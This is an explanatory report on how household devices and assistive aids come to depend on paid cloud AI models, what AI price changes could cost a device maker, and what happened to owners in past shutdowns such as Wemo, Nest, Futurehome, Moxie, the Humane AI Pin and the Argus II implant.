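# Consumer protection for household devices that depend on paid AI models

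## How does a household device come to depend on a paid AI model?

Household devices such as speakers, cameras, door locks and thermostats have connected to the internet for well over a decade. Some now also send part of their work to a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, and often on images and sound. It can interpret a loosely worded request and write an answer. Most such models run in data centers because they need far more computing power than a thermostat or doorbell has. AI vendors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these models and sell access to them, usually charging by the amount of use.

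The device maker, whose brand is on the product, has to keep paying the model's vendor for as long as people use the device, while the owner has often paid only once. The vendor can raise its price, limit how much the maker may use the model, or withdraw it. Any of these changes can remove functions from a device that is physically sound. When the loss leaves the device useless or nearly so, it is usually called bricking. How much the owner loses depends first on whether the model serves an added convenience or the device's core function, which is the job the owner bought it for, such as opening a door or holding a temperature.

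### One spoken command

Suppose the owner of a thermostat with a microphone says that the living room feels cold. The thermostat sends the recording to a server that the device maker runs or rents. Software there turns the sound into text and assembles a prompt, the full text that the model receives. The owner's remark is a small part of it. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026), a study of language models that control homes, reproduces a typical prompt. The prompt starts with instructions, then lists, room by room, the state of each device and the values it accepts (for example, a bedroom light that is on, at brightness 65 out of 100). It also contains the commands the model may use and the required answer format, and it ends with the request.

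The maker's server sends this prompt to the vendor's API, the interface through which one company's software sends requests to a model and gets answers. The API returns a short machine instruction, such as one to set the living room to 21 degrees. The server passes the instruction to the thermostat, which turns on the heating.

Often another company is involved, because the owner speaks to a smart speaker of a different brand. Amazon's developer documentation describes how this works for its assistant, Alexa. Alexa interprets the words and composes a message, called a directive, that contains the device's name, the new setting and data that authenticate the customer. The directive goes to an add-on, a small program that the device maker supplies and runs on Amazon's cloud service. The add-on contacts the maker's own cloud, which changes the device. The add-on then reports success or failure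 to Alexa, so that the speaker can confirm the result.

Devices that support Matter, an industry standard for smart homes, can receive the final command from Alexa over the home network, but the user's speech still goes to the cloud. Three Echo models in the United States offered local voice processing until Amazon ended that option on March 28, 2025. In an email to customers quoted by Data Center Dynamics, Amazon said it was ending the option because of new generative AI features that rely on the processing power of its cloud.

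The contracts follow the same route, except that the owner has no contract with the AI vendor, even though the vendor's model interpreted the request. The owner has a contract of sale with the shop and accepts the device maker's terms when opening an account in its app. The maker has a commercial contract with the AI vendor. An owner who uses an Alexa speaker also has an Amazon account and links it to the account with the maker.

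### What the maker buys

The maker buys metered access to the model and pays by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. A thousand tokens are roughly 750 English words, and vendors quote their rates per million tokens. According to its help pages, OpenAI charges a separate rate for each of three kinds of token: input, cached input and output.

Input is the prompt, and output is what the model writes. Cached input is text that the vendor has kept from an earlier request and can reuse at low cost. Output costs more than input and can include text that the owner never sees. Google's output charges, for example, include the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers.

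Rates vary widely between models. In late November 2026, OpenAI charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest general model, and $2 and $10 for the mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol. The small GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50 in October, according to CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing*. At these prices, Astra costs eighty times as much as Luna for the same number of tokens.

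Vendors also throttle customers by limiting how many requests they can make in a given period or by slowing the responses. Some vendors sell priority. OpenAI's customers, for example, can pay more for faster responses, but when the faster tier lacks capacity, OpenAI processes the request at standard speed and charges the standard price.

Each request also names a particular version of a model. For example, OpenAI lists both GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which is 20% cheaper. Two versions can respond differently to the same prompt, so a maker that switches versions has to test its product again. If the maker keeps using the old version, the vendor will eventually retire that model and stop answering requests to it.

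### Embedded and direct arrangements

In an embedded arrangement, the device maker buys access to the model and the owner has no contract with the AI vendor. Alexa+, the generative version of Alexa, is an example. Amazon (2026) built it on its own Nova models and on models from Anthropic, so Amazon makes the Echo speaker and supplies part of its AI, while Anthropic is a supplier the household never deals with. Apple has the same kind of arrangement for its assistant Siri. Apple's next generation of models will be based on Google's Gemini, according to the joint statement in Axios' *Apple picks Google to make Siri smarter* (2026). The two companies did not disclose the terms, but Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) mentions a planned payment of about $1 billion a year. Google runs the model behind its own speakers and cameras, so the owner's contract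 with the device maker is also a contract with the AI vendor.

In a direct arrangement, the owner connects the device to their own account with the AI vendor. Users of Home Assistant, a free program that controls devices of many brands from a home computer, can do this. The setup instructions in Home Assistant's *Anthropic* tell the owner to open an Anthropic account, enter a credit card and copy an API key (a secret code that identifies the account) into the program. The owner then chooses the model and pays for every request. Anthropic's commercial terms apply to this use even when the customer is a hobbyist. Home Assistant's *OpenAI* also advises owners to watch costs closely and set usage limits.

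Under the direct arrangement, each change in price or model affects the owner immediately, but the owner can switch to another vendor the same day. An owner in an embedded arrangement has to wait for the maker to respond.

### What works without payment, and what stops without the model

Most of the examples in 2026 involve one of two subscriptions. One is Google Home Premium, the successor to Nest Aware, which costs $10 a month for the Standard plan and $20 for Advanced, according to Google. Google may also add a cheaper tier. On December 2, Schenck and AssembleDebug found references to one in the code of Google's Home app, but nothing that settles which features it would include (*Google Home Premium could soon add a new 'Lite' subscription*, 2026).

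Alexa+ comes with a Prime membership in the United States and costs $19.99 a month without one. In Japan, where it arrived on October 29, Amazon (2026) plans to charge non-members ¥3,000 a month after a free trial phase. Anyone in the United States can use a limited text version free on the web and in the Alexa app. Echo speakers have no free version, according to Amazon's *Activate and Set Up Alexa+*. Fire TV had none either until August, when Amazon made Alexa+ free there for American users. Mehta (2026), in *Amazon is giving Fire TV owners Alexa Plus for free*, notes that the free version leaves out Routines and other home automation.

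The table sorts the functions of a connected home by their dependence on a model.

| Function | If the model stops | What owners get without a subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Core function (turning a bolt, holding a temperature) | Continues, if the device has its own controls | Works on current Google thermostats |
| Automation (lights on at dusk) | Saved routines can continue; writing new ones from a description stops | Google reserves "Help me create", which writes routines from a typed description, for paying customers |
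| Voice control | Stops, or falls back to an older assistant | Google's basic Gemini voice assistant; the original Alexa on Echo speakers |
| Recognition of people or objects | Detailed descriptions stop; simpler alerts may continue | Google's newer cameras give person, animal and vehicle alerts; familiar faces need Standard and written descriptions need Advanced |

The middle and right-hand columns cover different questions. An owner who cancels Google Home Premium keeps the Gemini voice assistant, which Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features* lists as available without a plan, but the assistant still needs Gemini. If Google withdrew the model without replacing it, people who had never paid for a subscription would lose voice control too.

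Lapsed subscriptions have so far done limited damage. *Here's What Happens To Your Google Nest Devices When The Subscription Ends* (Kenney, 2026) found that Nest cameras keep their live picture but lose their longer video history, displays lose some AI alerts, and the fourth-generation Nest thermostat needs no subscription. According to Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription*, an Echo goes back to the original Alexa when its Alexa+ benefits end. That is a good fallback as long as Amazon keeps the original Alexa running.

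No lock or thermostat is known to need a paid AI model for its core function today. This finding is based on the Google and Amazon ranges and on how these products work, not on a survey of every lock on sale. The paid features of Google Home Premium include no lock or thermostat functions. An ordinary smart lock has a motor that responds to a keypad, a key or an app, and none of these needs a language model. Where household devices do depend on paid AI models in 2026, it is for voice control, recognition and writing automations. Future locks and thermostats could lose a core function through an AI vendor's decision if they are designed to depend on its model.

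### Three owners

Three invented owners show how much the stakes can differ. All of them have an embedded arrangement.

The lock owner has a front-door lock with a keypad and an ordinary key. A model interprets spoken commands and recognizes family members through a camera. Without the model, the owner has to go back to typing a code, which is a nuisance, but the door still opens.

The thermostat owner paid $250 for a device with "AI included" and no subscription. About thirty times a day, the thermostat sends readings and remarks from the household to a model, which returns a new setting. If the model stops, the thermostat may follow a schedule stored inside it or have no sensible setting to return to, depending on a choice the maker made years earlier.

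The third owner is blind and uses a walking stick with a camera, which sends pictures to a model and speaks a description of obstacles ahead. The model performs the core function, so without it the stick can't describe obstacles.

### What the thermostat costs its maker

The cost of the thermostat's AI depends on the length of the prompts, which we have to assume. Suppose that each request has 2,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, with no caching. That is modest compared with Home Assistant, which by default sets aside 8,192 tokens of input for models that run on the owner's computer, and more for homes with many devices. But a thermostat's prompts need to cover only the thermostat, the rooms it heats and perhaps the weather.

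With GPT-6.2 Sol, each request costs half a cent, made up of $0.004 for input (2,000 tokens at $2 per million) and $0.001 for output (100 tokens at $10 per million). Thirty requests a day add up to 10,950 a year. The table shows the bill for one thermostat, with GPT-6 Luna for comparison. "Longer prompts" means 10,000 input tokens, with the output unchanged.

| Case | Sol, one year | Sol, ten years | Luna, one year | Luna, ten years |
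|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current price | $54.75 | $547.50 | $2.74 | $27.38 |
| Price doubled | $109.50 | $1,095.00 | $5.48 | $54.75 |
| Longer prompts | $229.95 | $2,299.50 | $11.50 | $114.98 |
| Both | $459.90 | $4,599.00 | $23.00 | $229.95 |

At today's price, the total bill for Sol exceeds the device's $250 sale price in the fifth year, or after thirteen months with longer prompts. By then the maker has already spent part of that $250 on parts, shipping and the shop's margin. Ten years of Luna cost less than $30, and even its worst case in the table stays just under the sale price. The choice of model and the length of prompts therefore each matter more to this maker than a doubling of the price, and prompts tend to get longer as a maker adds features.

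The half-cent assumption is not high. *Description-Guided Intermediate Representations* (2026), a study of software that turns spoken or written requests into home automations, estimated $10.68 to $11.73 per 1,000 requests at Google's regular prices, depending on the model setting. At thirty requests a day, that would be $117 to $128 a year, about twice the first figure for Sol, though the study's requests were probably harder than changing the temperature.

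The costs in the table could be too high for two reasons. First, OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal input rate for cached text on Sol, after a higher initial rate to store it for twelve hours. If the maker could store the whole prompt twice a day and reuse it for the other 28 requests, the yearly bill would fall from about $55 to about $20. The saving would be smaller in practice, because the room temperature changes and only the fixed part of the prompt can be cached. Second, newer models are often cheaper. GPT-6 Luna costs half as much for input as GPT-5.6 Luna, its predecessor on CostBench's list. A maker that keeps moving to the latest small model may well see its costs fall over ten years, provided that it still employs people to test each move.

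The walking aid, by contrast, works continuously while its owner is out. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for an active session with its live voice model. At that rate, one hour a day costs $1,095 a year per user.

### Six ways the service can change

The thermostat's maker faces more than a price risk. The service behind a device can change in six ways:

1. The price rises. OpenAI has already announced one increase: its "Ultrafast" service for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from March 1. A discount can also disappear. OpenAI is winding down Flex, a slower service at half price.
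2. The vendor throttles requests. A thermostat that gets an answer ten minutes late has lost little. A walking aid that gets one ten seconds late has failed.
3. A model that behaves differently takes the place of the old one. In January 2026 Amazon told Prime members that it would move their assistant to Alexa+ automatically. Android Authority reported that they could not decline in advance, though they could go back afterwards with a spoken command.
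4. The vendor retires the model. A maker that has paid to adapt a model to its own devices can lose that work too, since OpenAI ties the life of an adapted model to that of the model underneath.
5. The vendor cuts off the maker's account, for instance over an unpaid bill or a breach of its rules. Every device that relies on the account then loses the model at once.
6. The maker or the vendor becomes insolvent. If the maker fails, nobody pays for the model or runs the server between it and the device. If the vendor fails, every maker that relied on it needs a replacement.

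In an embedded arrangement, none of these alone determines what the owner experiences, because the device's maker chooses how to respond. If the model's price rises, the thermostat's maker can absorb the cost, switch to a cheaper model, send fewer requests, start charging a subscription or drop the feature. Its small print may allow several of these responses. For example, Google's Home Premium offer includes the words "Features subject to change".

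A temporary outage is a separate case, even if the owner cannot tell the difference at first, because the same model returns at the same price once the vendor's servers or the home's internet connection recovers. When the connection to Anthropic breaks, Home Assistant marks the assistant as unavailable until the connection works again. When Anthropic retires the model, Home Assistant instead opens a repair notice, and the owner has to choose another model.

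## What happened to owners when connected devices were cut off or repriced?

Makers were switching off connected devices well before any of the devices used a language model. In 2016 Nest, then a sister company of Google, shut down the servers behind Revolv, a home hub that had cost about $300. As with the hypothetical thermostat sold with "AI included", owners paid once while the maker kept paying for servers and staff. When makers stopped paying these costs or asked owners to pay them, some owners got six months' notice and kept a device that still did its main job, while others got ten days' notice and no refund.

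### Services ended by a maker that stayed in business

Belkin, an electronics company, announced in July 2025 that it would end support for most of its Wemo plugs, switches and other home devices on January 31, 2026. T3's *Belkin ends support for Wemo smart home devices* put the number of affected products at 27. A Wemo plug cost roughly $25. Without the app, the owner can still turn the plug on and off with its button, but can no longer control it remotely or by voice through Alexa or Google.

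Some owners kept more than that because their devices also worked with HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling a home from an iPhone. Four Wemo products connect to HomeKit over Thread, a low-power home radio network, and 9to5Google listed them as unaffected. AppleInsider's *HomeKit may keep some Wemo devices alive after shutdown in 2026* reports that most Wemo products made after 2021 also support HomeKit, but owners had to connect them before the deadline. Belkin repeated that condition in a final email a week before the shutdown, which 9to5Google (2026) reproduced. Schoutsen, the founder of Home Assistant, wrote in his newsletter *You don’t own it if they can break it* that he expected existing connections to Home Assistant to keep working inside the home, but believed nobody would be able to set up a new or factory-reset Wemo device without Belkin's app.

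Belkin offered Wemo owners little compensation. According to 9to5Mac, it said that owners whose product was still under warranty on January 31 "may be eligible for a partial refund" and that it would not process requests before that date. It did not disclose the amounts. Belkin had sold some of the affected products as recently as 2023, but few were still under warranty when the refunds opened. It recommended taking out-of-warranty devices that could not use HomeKit to an electronic waste center. TechRadar's *Belkin is pulling the plug on its Wemo smart home range tomorrow* (2026) quotes the company's explanation for the shutdown, which was that it had to focus its resources on other parts of the business.

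Google gave owners of its oldest thermostats about the same notice and a better offer. On April 25, 2025, it announced that the 2011 and 2012 Nest Learning Thermostats and the 2014 European version would lose their connection on October 25. Google said it had become "increasingly challenging" to update such early hardware, according to 9to5Google (2025). The thermostats cost about $250 new, and most had been installed for much of a decade.

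Older Nest thermostats still control the heating without Google's support. Which?'s *Google withdrawing support for older Nest thermostats* informed British owners that they could still set temperatures and change schedules on the device itself. Owners lost phone and voice control, notifications, and the automatic switch to an economy setting when everyone's phone has left the house.

Owners with a Nest Protect, Nest's smoke and carbon monoxide alarm, also lost a safety function. The alarm could make the thermostat shut off the heating in an emergency, but Google's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)* warns that the two devices disconnect and this shut-off no longer runs. The alarm still sounds, but an owner who skimmed the email for news about the app could easily have missed the change. The notice also says the old thermostats will continue to send diagnostic logs,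 so Google still receives data from devices it no longer lets owners access by phone.

Owners of early Nest Learning Thermostats in the United States could buy the current model for $149.99, a discount of $130 according to CE Pro's *Google to End Support for Early Nest Learning Thermostats* (2025). Canadians had a similar offer, and both ran until the end of 2025. Google made no such offer of a new Nest in Europe, where it was ending sales of new Nest thermostats, as Android Central's *Google is dropping support for the first two generations of Nest Learning Thermostat* (2025) reported. The discount was a sales promotion as well as compensation, and it depended on Google still selling thermostats.

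### Free functions that moved behind a fee

Wink made a hub that connected lights, locks and sensors from many brands. The second version sold for $99, and Wink advertised it as free of monthly fees. On May 6, 2020, the company told customers they would have to pay $4.99 a month starting May 13. Anyone who declined would lose the app, voice control and all automations, although a lamp or lock would still respond to its own switch or key. Wink postponed the charge after many complaints, then introduced it in late July.

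Wink acknowledged that it charged a monthly fee because it had relied on one-time income from hardware to cover the ongoing costs of cloud services, development and customer support. At $4.99 a month, an owner would pay the price of the hub again in twenty months.

The Norwegian company Futurehome went further by altering hubs that people already owned. Its hub controls thermostats, lights, car chargers and alarms, and Futurehome's *Smarthub II* lists it at NOK 2,799, roughly $275. According to Schoutsen, Futurehome had promised buyers no subscription fees. It went bankrupt in May 2025. A new company, FHSD Connect AS, bought the rights to the platform from the bankruptcy estate, kept the brand name and introduced a subscription on June 26.

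Futurehome's subscription fee was about NOK 1,200 a year, according to *Breaking Free* (2026), a report by Norway's consumer council, Forbrukerrådet. Futurehome's *FAQ Subscription* now lists it as NOK 1,380, so two years cost nearly as much as the hub. Schoutsen estimates that Futurehome had 38,000 customers, while Fight to Repair's *Gotcha! How Smart Device Makers Are Using Software Updates To Seize Control* estimates about 30,000. All customers got a four-week free trial, which is slightly shorter than the 30 days' notice that Futurehome's *Terms of Use* (2025) promise for later price changes.

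Futurehome sent the hubs of people who did not pay a firmware update, which changed the software stored in the device, rather than just closing its servers to them. Schoutsen quotes an account in which an unnamed Futurehome engineer confirmed that the company had designed the new firmware to enforce the lockout. Without a subscription, the app stopped working even inside the home, and automations that had run on the hub froze. The hub's local API, which lets other software in the house control it, was to shut down after a short grace period. Schoutsen had long advised people that a device with local control would keep working whatever its maker did, and he conceded that this was not true of Futurehome's hubs.

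Futurehome's FAQ now states that owners can use the local API without a subscription, though this "may" change. Futurehome (2026) reported that its software update of October 5, 2026 fixed local access on hubs where it had stopped working. The entry doesn't say why access had stopped, so the update may have ended a deliberate block or repaired an ordinary fault. Either way, technically able owners who refuse to pay now seem able to regain access to their hubs.

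Other owners have manual control, and some had to prepare for it. Futurehome told customers who did not want to subscribe to set their water heater's relay permanently to "on" before the trial ended. They also had to switch off the fire alarm service in the app and make sure their smoke detectors were linked directly by radio, so that one alarm would still set off the rest. Wall thermostats and wired light switches still work by hand, but wireless switches that signal through the hub stop working. Most of the attached devices use open radio standards, so an owner may be able to move them to another company's hub, though Futurehome doesn't guarantee it.

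Futurehome's new terms confirm that the equipment is the customer's property but also allow the company to change the equipment's firmware "without further notice". Some owners tried to undo the change, and Louis Rossmann, a repair campaigner, pledged $5,000 to anyone who restored the lost functions. Futurehome closed its user forum in June 2025 and fought attempts to crack its firmware, according to Techdirt's *Smart Home Device Maker Renders Devices Dumb*.

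Norway's official response has so far been mainly criticism. Forbrukerrådet wrote that many consumers felt pressured to pay for hardware they had already bought and installed, and that they described the change as extortion-like. It can advise and campaign, but the power to intervene against a company lies with a separate body, the Consumer Authority, and with the courts. No order or judgment against the fee appears to have been published.

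Futurehome's bankruptcy makes an individual claim harder. Forbrukerrådet's general advice warns that a bankruptcy estate often has nothing left for consumers. It also says that the buyer of a faulty product can complain to a supplier or manufacturer further up the supply chain if the time for complaints has not run out. Futurehome was itself the manufacturer, so a claim against the manufacturer would be a claim against the same estate. A household that bought its hub from an electrician who is still in business can complain to the electrician, provided that a function removed by software counts as a fault.

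Charging fees is only one way for a maker to earn more from devices it has already sold. Echelon, which makes exercise bikes and rowing machines, sent out an update in 2025 that required its machines to connect to the internet even for manual workouts. According to Fight to Repair, the update also cut off QZ, an independent app that had worked with the machines for more than five years. Samsung put ads on the screens of refrigerators that had cost $1,899 or more. A maker with a monthly bill from an AI vendor could use any of these methods, and most devices that could run a language model service accept remote updates.

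### Neato and the promise of five years

Neato made robot vacuum cleaners, the best of which cost around $800. Its German parent, Vorwerk, closed the company in 2023 but said it would keep the cloud service running for at least five years. In October 2025, Vorwerk told owners that it was shutting the service down because security standards and regulations had changed and it could no longer run the old systems safely.

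A Neato robot vacuum still cleans when someone presses its start button, but it has lost its schedules, its remote control and the no-go zones that owners had drawn on a map. That is a fairly mild loss for a vacuum cleaner, and Vorwerk's security argument may well be sincere, since an unmaintained server that can steer machines in people's homes is a real hazard. But Vorwerk, Neato's parent company, was solvent and had publicly committed to a fixed period of support, and it ended that support about halfway through.

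### Moxie: a robot that lost its language model

Moxie was a small robot with an animated face, made by the American company Embodied to help children aged about five to ten practice conversation and talk about feelings. Its final retail price was $799. The robot could move, listen and display its face on its own, but its conversation depended on Embodied's cloud service, which called a large language model.

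In early December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing because an investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last moment. It told parents that its robots might stop working within days, but could not give a date. It offered no refunds, but gave parents a letter to help them explain the loss to their children.

Some weeks later the company's engineers released OpenMoxie, free software that does the job of the closed cloud service from a computer in the owner's home. Getting it to work takes four steps:

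1. The robot installs a final update that allows it to connect to a server other than Embodied's. It had to fetch this update while Embodied's own servers were still running.
2. The owner installs Docker, a program for running packaged software, on a home computer and uses it to start OpenMoxie.
3. The owner opens an account with OpenAI, adds a means of payment and copies an API key into OpenMoxie's settings page.
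4. The settings page displays a code, which the robot reads with its camera. The code contains the address of the home computer, and the robot connects to it.

From then on, the computer has to be running whenever the child wants to talk. OpenMoxie takes what the child says, adds instructions about how Moxie should behave, sends the text to OpenAI's model and passes the reply back to the robot to speak. Parents have moved from an embedded arrangement to a direct one, in which they pay OpenAI for each exchange. The code is open, so a programmer could connect Moxie to a model on a home computer instead, but the standard setup needs an OpenAI account.

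The AI bill for one robot is probably small. If a child has sixty exchanges with the robot every day, each as long as the thermostat requests priced earlier, the model would cost about $110 a year with GPT-6.2 Sol or $5.50 with GPT-6 Luna at late 2026 rates, plus the cost of turning speech into text. Prices were not very different when Embodied closed. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

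These figures suggest that the cost of the model alone did not cause the company to fail. The gap that an outside investor was covering also included salaries, servers and the development of the robot. A household can take over the API bill because it does not have to pay for the rest. It does need someone who is comfortable with Docker, and a family that bought a talking toy for a six-year-old may not have anyone who is. Customers also could not have counted on Embodied's engineers being willing to publish the software as the company was closing.

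### The Humane AI Pin: sold without its customers

The AI Pin was a small computer worn on clothing that answered spoken questions, made calls and projected text onto the wearer's palm. The American start-up Humane launched it in April 2024 for $699, plus a compulsory $24 monthly subscription that included a phone line.

On February 18, 2025, HP agreed to pay $116 million for Humane's software, patents and much of its staff, but it did not take over the Pin. Humane told owners the same day that their devices would stop connecting to its servers at noon Pacific time on February 28. Calls, messages and questions to the assistant would stop working, and Humane would delete customers' stored data. It said that functions that needed no connection, such as the battery indicator, would still work.

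Humane refunded only Pins still within 90 days of shipment, meaning those shipped on or after November 15, 2024, and owners had to apply by February 27. Someone who bought the Pin at launch had spent about $940 by then on the device and ten months of subscription, and got no refund.

Paying a subscription therefore did not protect these owners, although subscriptions are the usual way to cover running costs that a one-time sale does not. HP's purchase did not protect them either, even though HP was large and solvent. It bought the assets it wanted but did not take on the duty to serve existing customers.

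### The beds of October 2025

On October 20, 2025, a fault at an Amazon data center region in Virginia took down websites and apps around the world for much of a day. Smart beds were also affected. Many accounts don't name a brand, but Eight Sleep's chief executive acknowledged the problem and apologized. The company's Pod, a mattress cover that heats and cools the sleeper with water, costs more than $2,000. Some versions come with a base that raises the head or legs.

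Eight Sleep's app could control the Pod bed only through the cloud, even when the phone was on the bed. During an outage, owners reported that they could not turn down the heat, and a few reported that their bed was stuck upright. Within days Eight Sleep released an outage mode, which lets the phone control the bed directly over Bluetooth. The bed already had the hardware for this, but Eight Sleep had not written the software until the outage showed it was needed.

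### Which facts went with a soft landing

| Case | Typical price | Notice | What still worked | What owners received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wemo | $25 for a plug | Over six months | Buttons; HomeKit, if connected in time | Partial refund, only under warranty |
| Nest thermostats | $250 | Six months | Temperature and schedules, set on the device | $130 off a new model in the US |
| Wink | $99 | One week, extended to almost twelve | Switches and keys of the attached devices | Full service for $4.99 a month |
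| Futurehome | NOK 2,799 | Four-week trial | Manual control; local API, at least since October 2026 | Full service for NOK 1,380 a year |
| Neato | Up to about $800 | Closed years before the promised date | Start button | No general refund known |
| Moxie | $799 | No fixed date; possibly days | No conversation without OpenMoxie | Free replacement software, no refund |
| AI Pin | $699 and $24 a month | Ten days | Battery indicator | Refund for Pins shipped since November 15, 2024 |
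| Eight Sleep (outage) | Over $2,000 | None | Little control for some owners | Apology and an offline mode |

These cases became known because owners complained and journalists wrote about them. Nobody can estimate from them how often owners of connected devices have such problems, because a maker that keeps an old server running for fifteen years does not make the news.

Among the devices in the table, where the core function ran best predicts what the owner kept. The Nest thermostat and the Neato robot had the necessary controls and software on board, so they kept working as ordinary appliances. Moxie and the AI Pin ran their core function on a server and became useless when it closed. A second way to control a device also helped, such as HomeKit for Wemo or open radio standards for the devices around a Futurehome hub, but often only for people who had used it before the deadline or knew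 how to set it up. The main reason for caution about this pattern is Futurehome's update, which shows that a maker can remove a local function as long as it controls the firmware.

Google and Belkin, which were staying in business and had brands to protect, gave owners about six months' notice, while companies that were closing or selling up gave days. The price of the device made no visible difference, and the owner of a $25 plug had far longer to prepare than the owner of a $799 robot. Earlier promises also gave owners little protection. Wink and Futurehome had sold their hubs as subscription-free, and Vorwerk had promised five years of service.

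None of these losses is known to have started with an AI vendor. OpenAI and its competitors were still selling access to their models when the Moxie and AI Pin services shut down, but the companies that made the devices had stopped buying it.

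## What changes when the device is a mobility or medical aid?

Most of the owners in these cases lost money and convenience. Someone who needs a device to see, stand or leave the house can lose much more, because there may be no substitute and a sudden stop can cause an injury. In 2013, Barbara Campbell, who is blind, was about to walk down a flight of stairs in a New York subway station when the implant in her left eye beeped and shut down. It never worked again, according to Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022). A user would be in the same position if the service behind a device ended without warning, although no company had decided to switch off Campbell's implant.

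Waiting for a repair does harm too. iFixit cites a survey in which 62% of wheelchair users in Colorado waited an average of a month or more for repairs, and 40% waited at least seven weeks.

Users often do not choose or pay for the aid by themselves. An insurer, a hospital or a charity may have bought it, or the manufacturer may have donated it. In June 2026, Meta announced that it would give away thousands of its camera glasses (Diaz, 2026, *Meta will donate thousands of Ray-Ban AI glasses to 'legally blind' vets*). A sales contract gives rights to the buyer, so a user who received the aid from someone else may have no claim against the seller. The payer can also delay repairs. David Ortiz, a Colorado legislator who uses a wheelchair, complained in New Mobility's *'Right to Repair' Bill Aims to Empower Colorado Power Wheelchair Users* about needing prior approval for every small repair.

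### Second Sight and the Argus II

The Californian company Second Sight made Campbell's implant, the Argus II. It gives a crude form of sight to people with retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease of the retina. A camera in a pair of glasses sends video to a small computer that the user wears. The computer reduces the picture to 60 points and sends it back to the glasses, which transmit it to the implant. Its electrodes stimulate the retina, and the user perceives patches of light and dark. Terry Byland, who has an implant in each eye, could make out the white stripes of a crosswalk.

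Surgeons implanted the Argus II in more than 350 people, but its revenue fell far short of Second Sight's costs. The company spent more than $300 million on artificial vision over 24 years and earned less than $32 million from the Argus II in seven years, according to Foundation Fighting Blindness' *Second Sight Agrees to Merger to Maintain Retinal and Cortical Prostheses Programs* (2022).

In 2019 the company stopped making the Argus II to concentrate on Orion, a brain implant. That July it told Argus users in writing that their level of support would not change and that it had secured future supplies. Eight months later it ran out of money. It laid off more than 80 of its 108 employees, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, and sold its laboratory equipment, laptops and shelves.

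Second Sight did not tell the users. Ross Doerr, who was expecting a software upgrade, heard about the layoffs when he called his rehabilitation therapist, who had just lost her job. Another man's wearable computer broke in November 2020, and he had to find a refurbished one by appealing for it himself. The company had some spare glasses and computers. But Eliza Strickland, one of the two journalists who uncovered the story, told Science Friday that as far as she knew, most users learned of these only from a letter sent after the reporting had begun.

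Sandberg's *Your eyes will be discontinued* compares the case with the bricking of other smart devices. The cases are only partly alike, because the Argus II needed no remote server and many implants kept working after the company had almost vanished. Users instead lost access to spare parts and expert knowledge. When Doerr's doctor wanted to check for a brain tumor, Doerr could not find out whether an MRI scan was safe with the implant. Nobody can repair the part inside the eye, so a user whose implant fails must leave it in or have it surgically removed.

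Later owners of the technology have continued some support. Second Sight merged with a maker of drug implants in August 2022, and its vision business became a subsidiary called Cortigent. A year later, Argus users could expect a dwindling supply of replacement parts and no new retinal devices, according to StatNano (2023). The US medical device regulator had approved a change to the external parts (FDA, 2021), but such an approval allows a company to sell a part without requiring it to make one.

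Koff (2026) reports in *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* that Cortigent now plans to merge with a company that used to make conferencing equipment. The deal is meant to raise $10 million to $15 million, and Koff expects most of it to fund early work on Orion. Cortigent has no operating revenue, and its auditors have expressed substantial doubt that it can stay in business.

### The exoskeleton that needed a watch

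Michael Straight, a former jockey, has been paralyzed from the chest down since a fall in a race in 2009. People in horse racing helped raise the money for a ReWalk exoskeleton, a motorized frame that moves the wearer's legs, and he took it home in 2015. He walked in it two or three times a week. According to the Sun Journal, the walking reduced his leg spasms and helped regulate his bladder and bowels.

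In June 2024 the watch that controls the exoskeleton stopped working, which made the machine useless. Lifeward, the manufacturer, told Straight that it no longer serviced machines more than five years old. He offered to repair it himself and asked where to find the parts. His contact at the company told him to search the internet, where he found the right battery but not the small piece that connects it to the watch. He spent three months calling and leaving messages.

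Straight then went to a local television station, WTLV. After its report, Lifeward's chief executive, Larry Jasinski, apologized and sent him a new watch overnight. Jasinski said that the FDA had approved the exoskeleton for five years of use, but that this repair was minor and did not materially affect the machine's structure. The approval therefore had not prevented the repair. Lifeward had applied its age limit without considering which part had failed, and it kept the limit for everyone else.

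Jasinski also encouraged Straight to buy a newer model, which costs about $100,000. Medicare, the American public insurance for older and disabled people, finalized its payment rules for such devices in April 2024, according to Lifeward's *Medicare Finalizes Reimbursement for the ReWalk Personal Exoskeleton*. It pays 80%, which leaves the patient about $20,000 to pay. It does not cover injuries as high on the spine as Straight's, though Jasinski promised to argue his case.

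### Aids that use remote AI in 2026

Neither Campbell nor Straight depended on a language model. Newer aids for blind people do, to very different degrees.

The WeWALK Smart Cane 2 needs a language model only for an extra feature, a voice assistant that answers questions about landmarks or menus. WeWALK presents the product as four layers, starting with an ordinary cane and adding obstacle warnings, navigation and finally the AI assistant. The cane itself needs no service, and its sensors detect obstacles above the ground. Navigation needs a phone, an app and, for live bus times, an internet connection.

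The model behind that assistant has changed. AppleVis' *WeWALK Smart Cane 2* described it as OpenAI's ChatGPT, while the British charity RNIB now sells a version that uses Google's Gemini (RNIB's *WeWalk Smart Cane 2 AI*). Because this is an embedded arrangement, WeWALK chose the model. A cane that can switch between AI vendors depends less on either one.

At launch, buyers could pay $850 for the cane plus $4.99 a month for the assistant, or $1,150 with the AI included and no further fees, according to tech360.tv. The extra $300 equals about sixty months of subscription. Someone who chose the more expensive version comes out ahead only if WeWALK keeps the assistant running for more than five years, which the promise of "no further fees" does not guarantee.

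Glide, a pair of wheels on a long handle made by the American company Glidance, does more of the guiding itself. The user nudges it forward, and it steers around obstacles. In a talk on Dailymotion, its founder said it costs $1,499 plus a $30 subscription. The fee is apparently monthly, since Double Tap's *Mobility Aid Glidance Price Announced And Deposit Scheme Launched* (2024) describes an offer of three free months. At that rate, a user would have paid as much for the service as for the device after fifty months.

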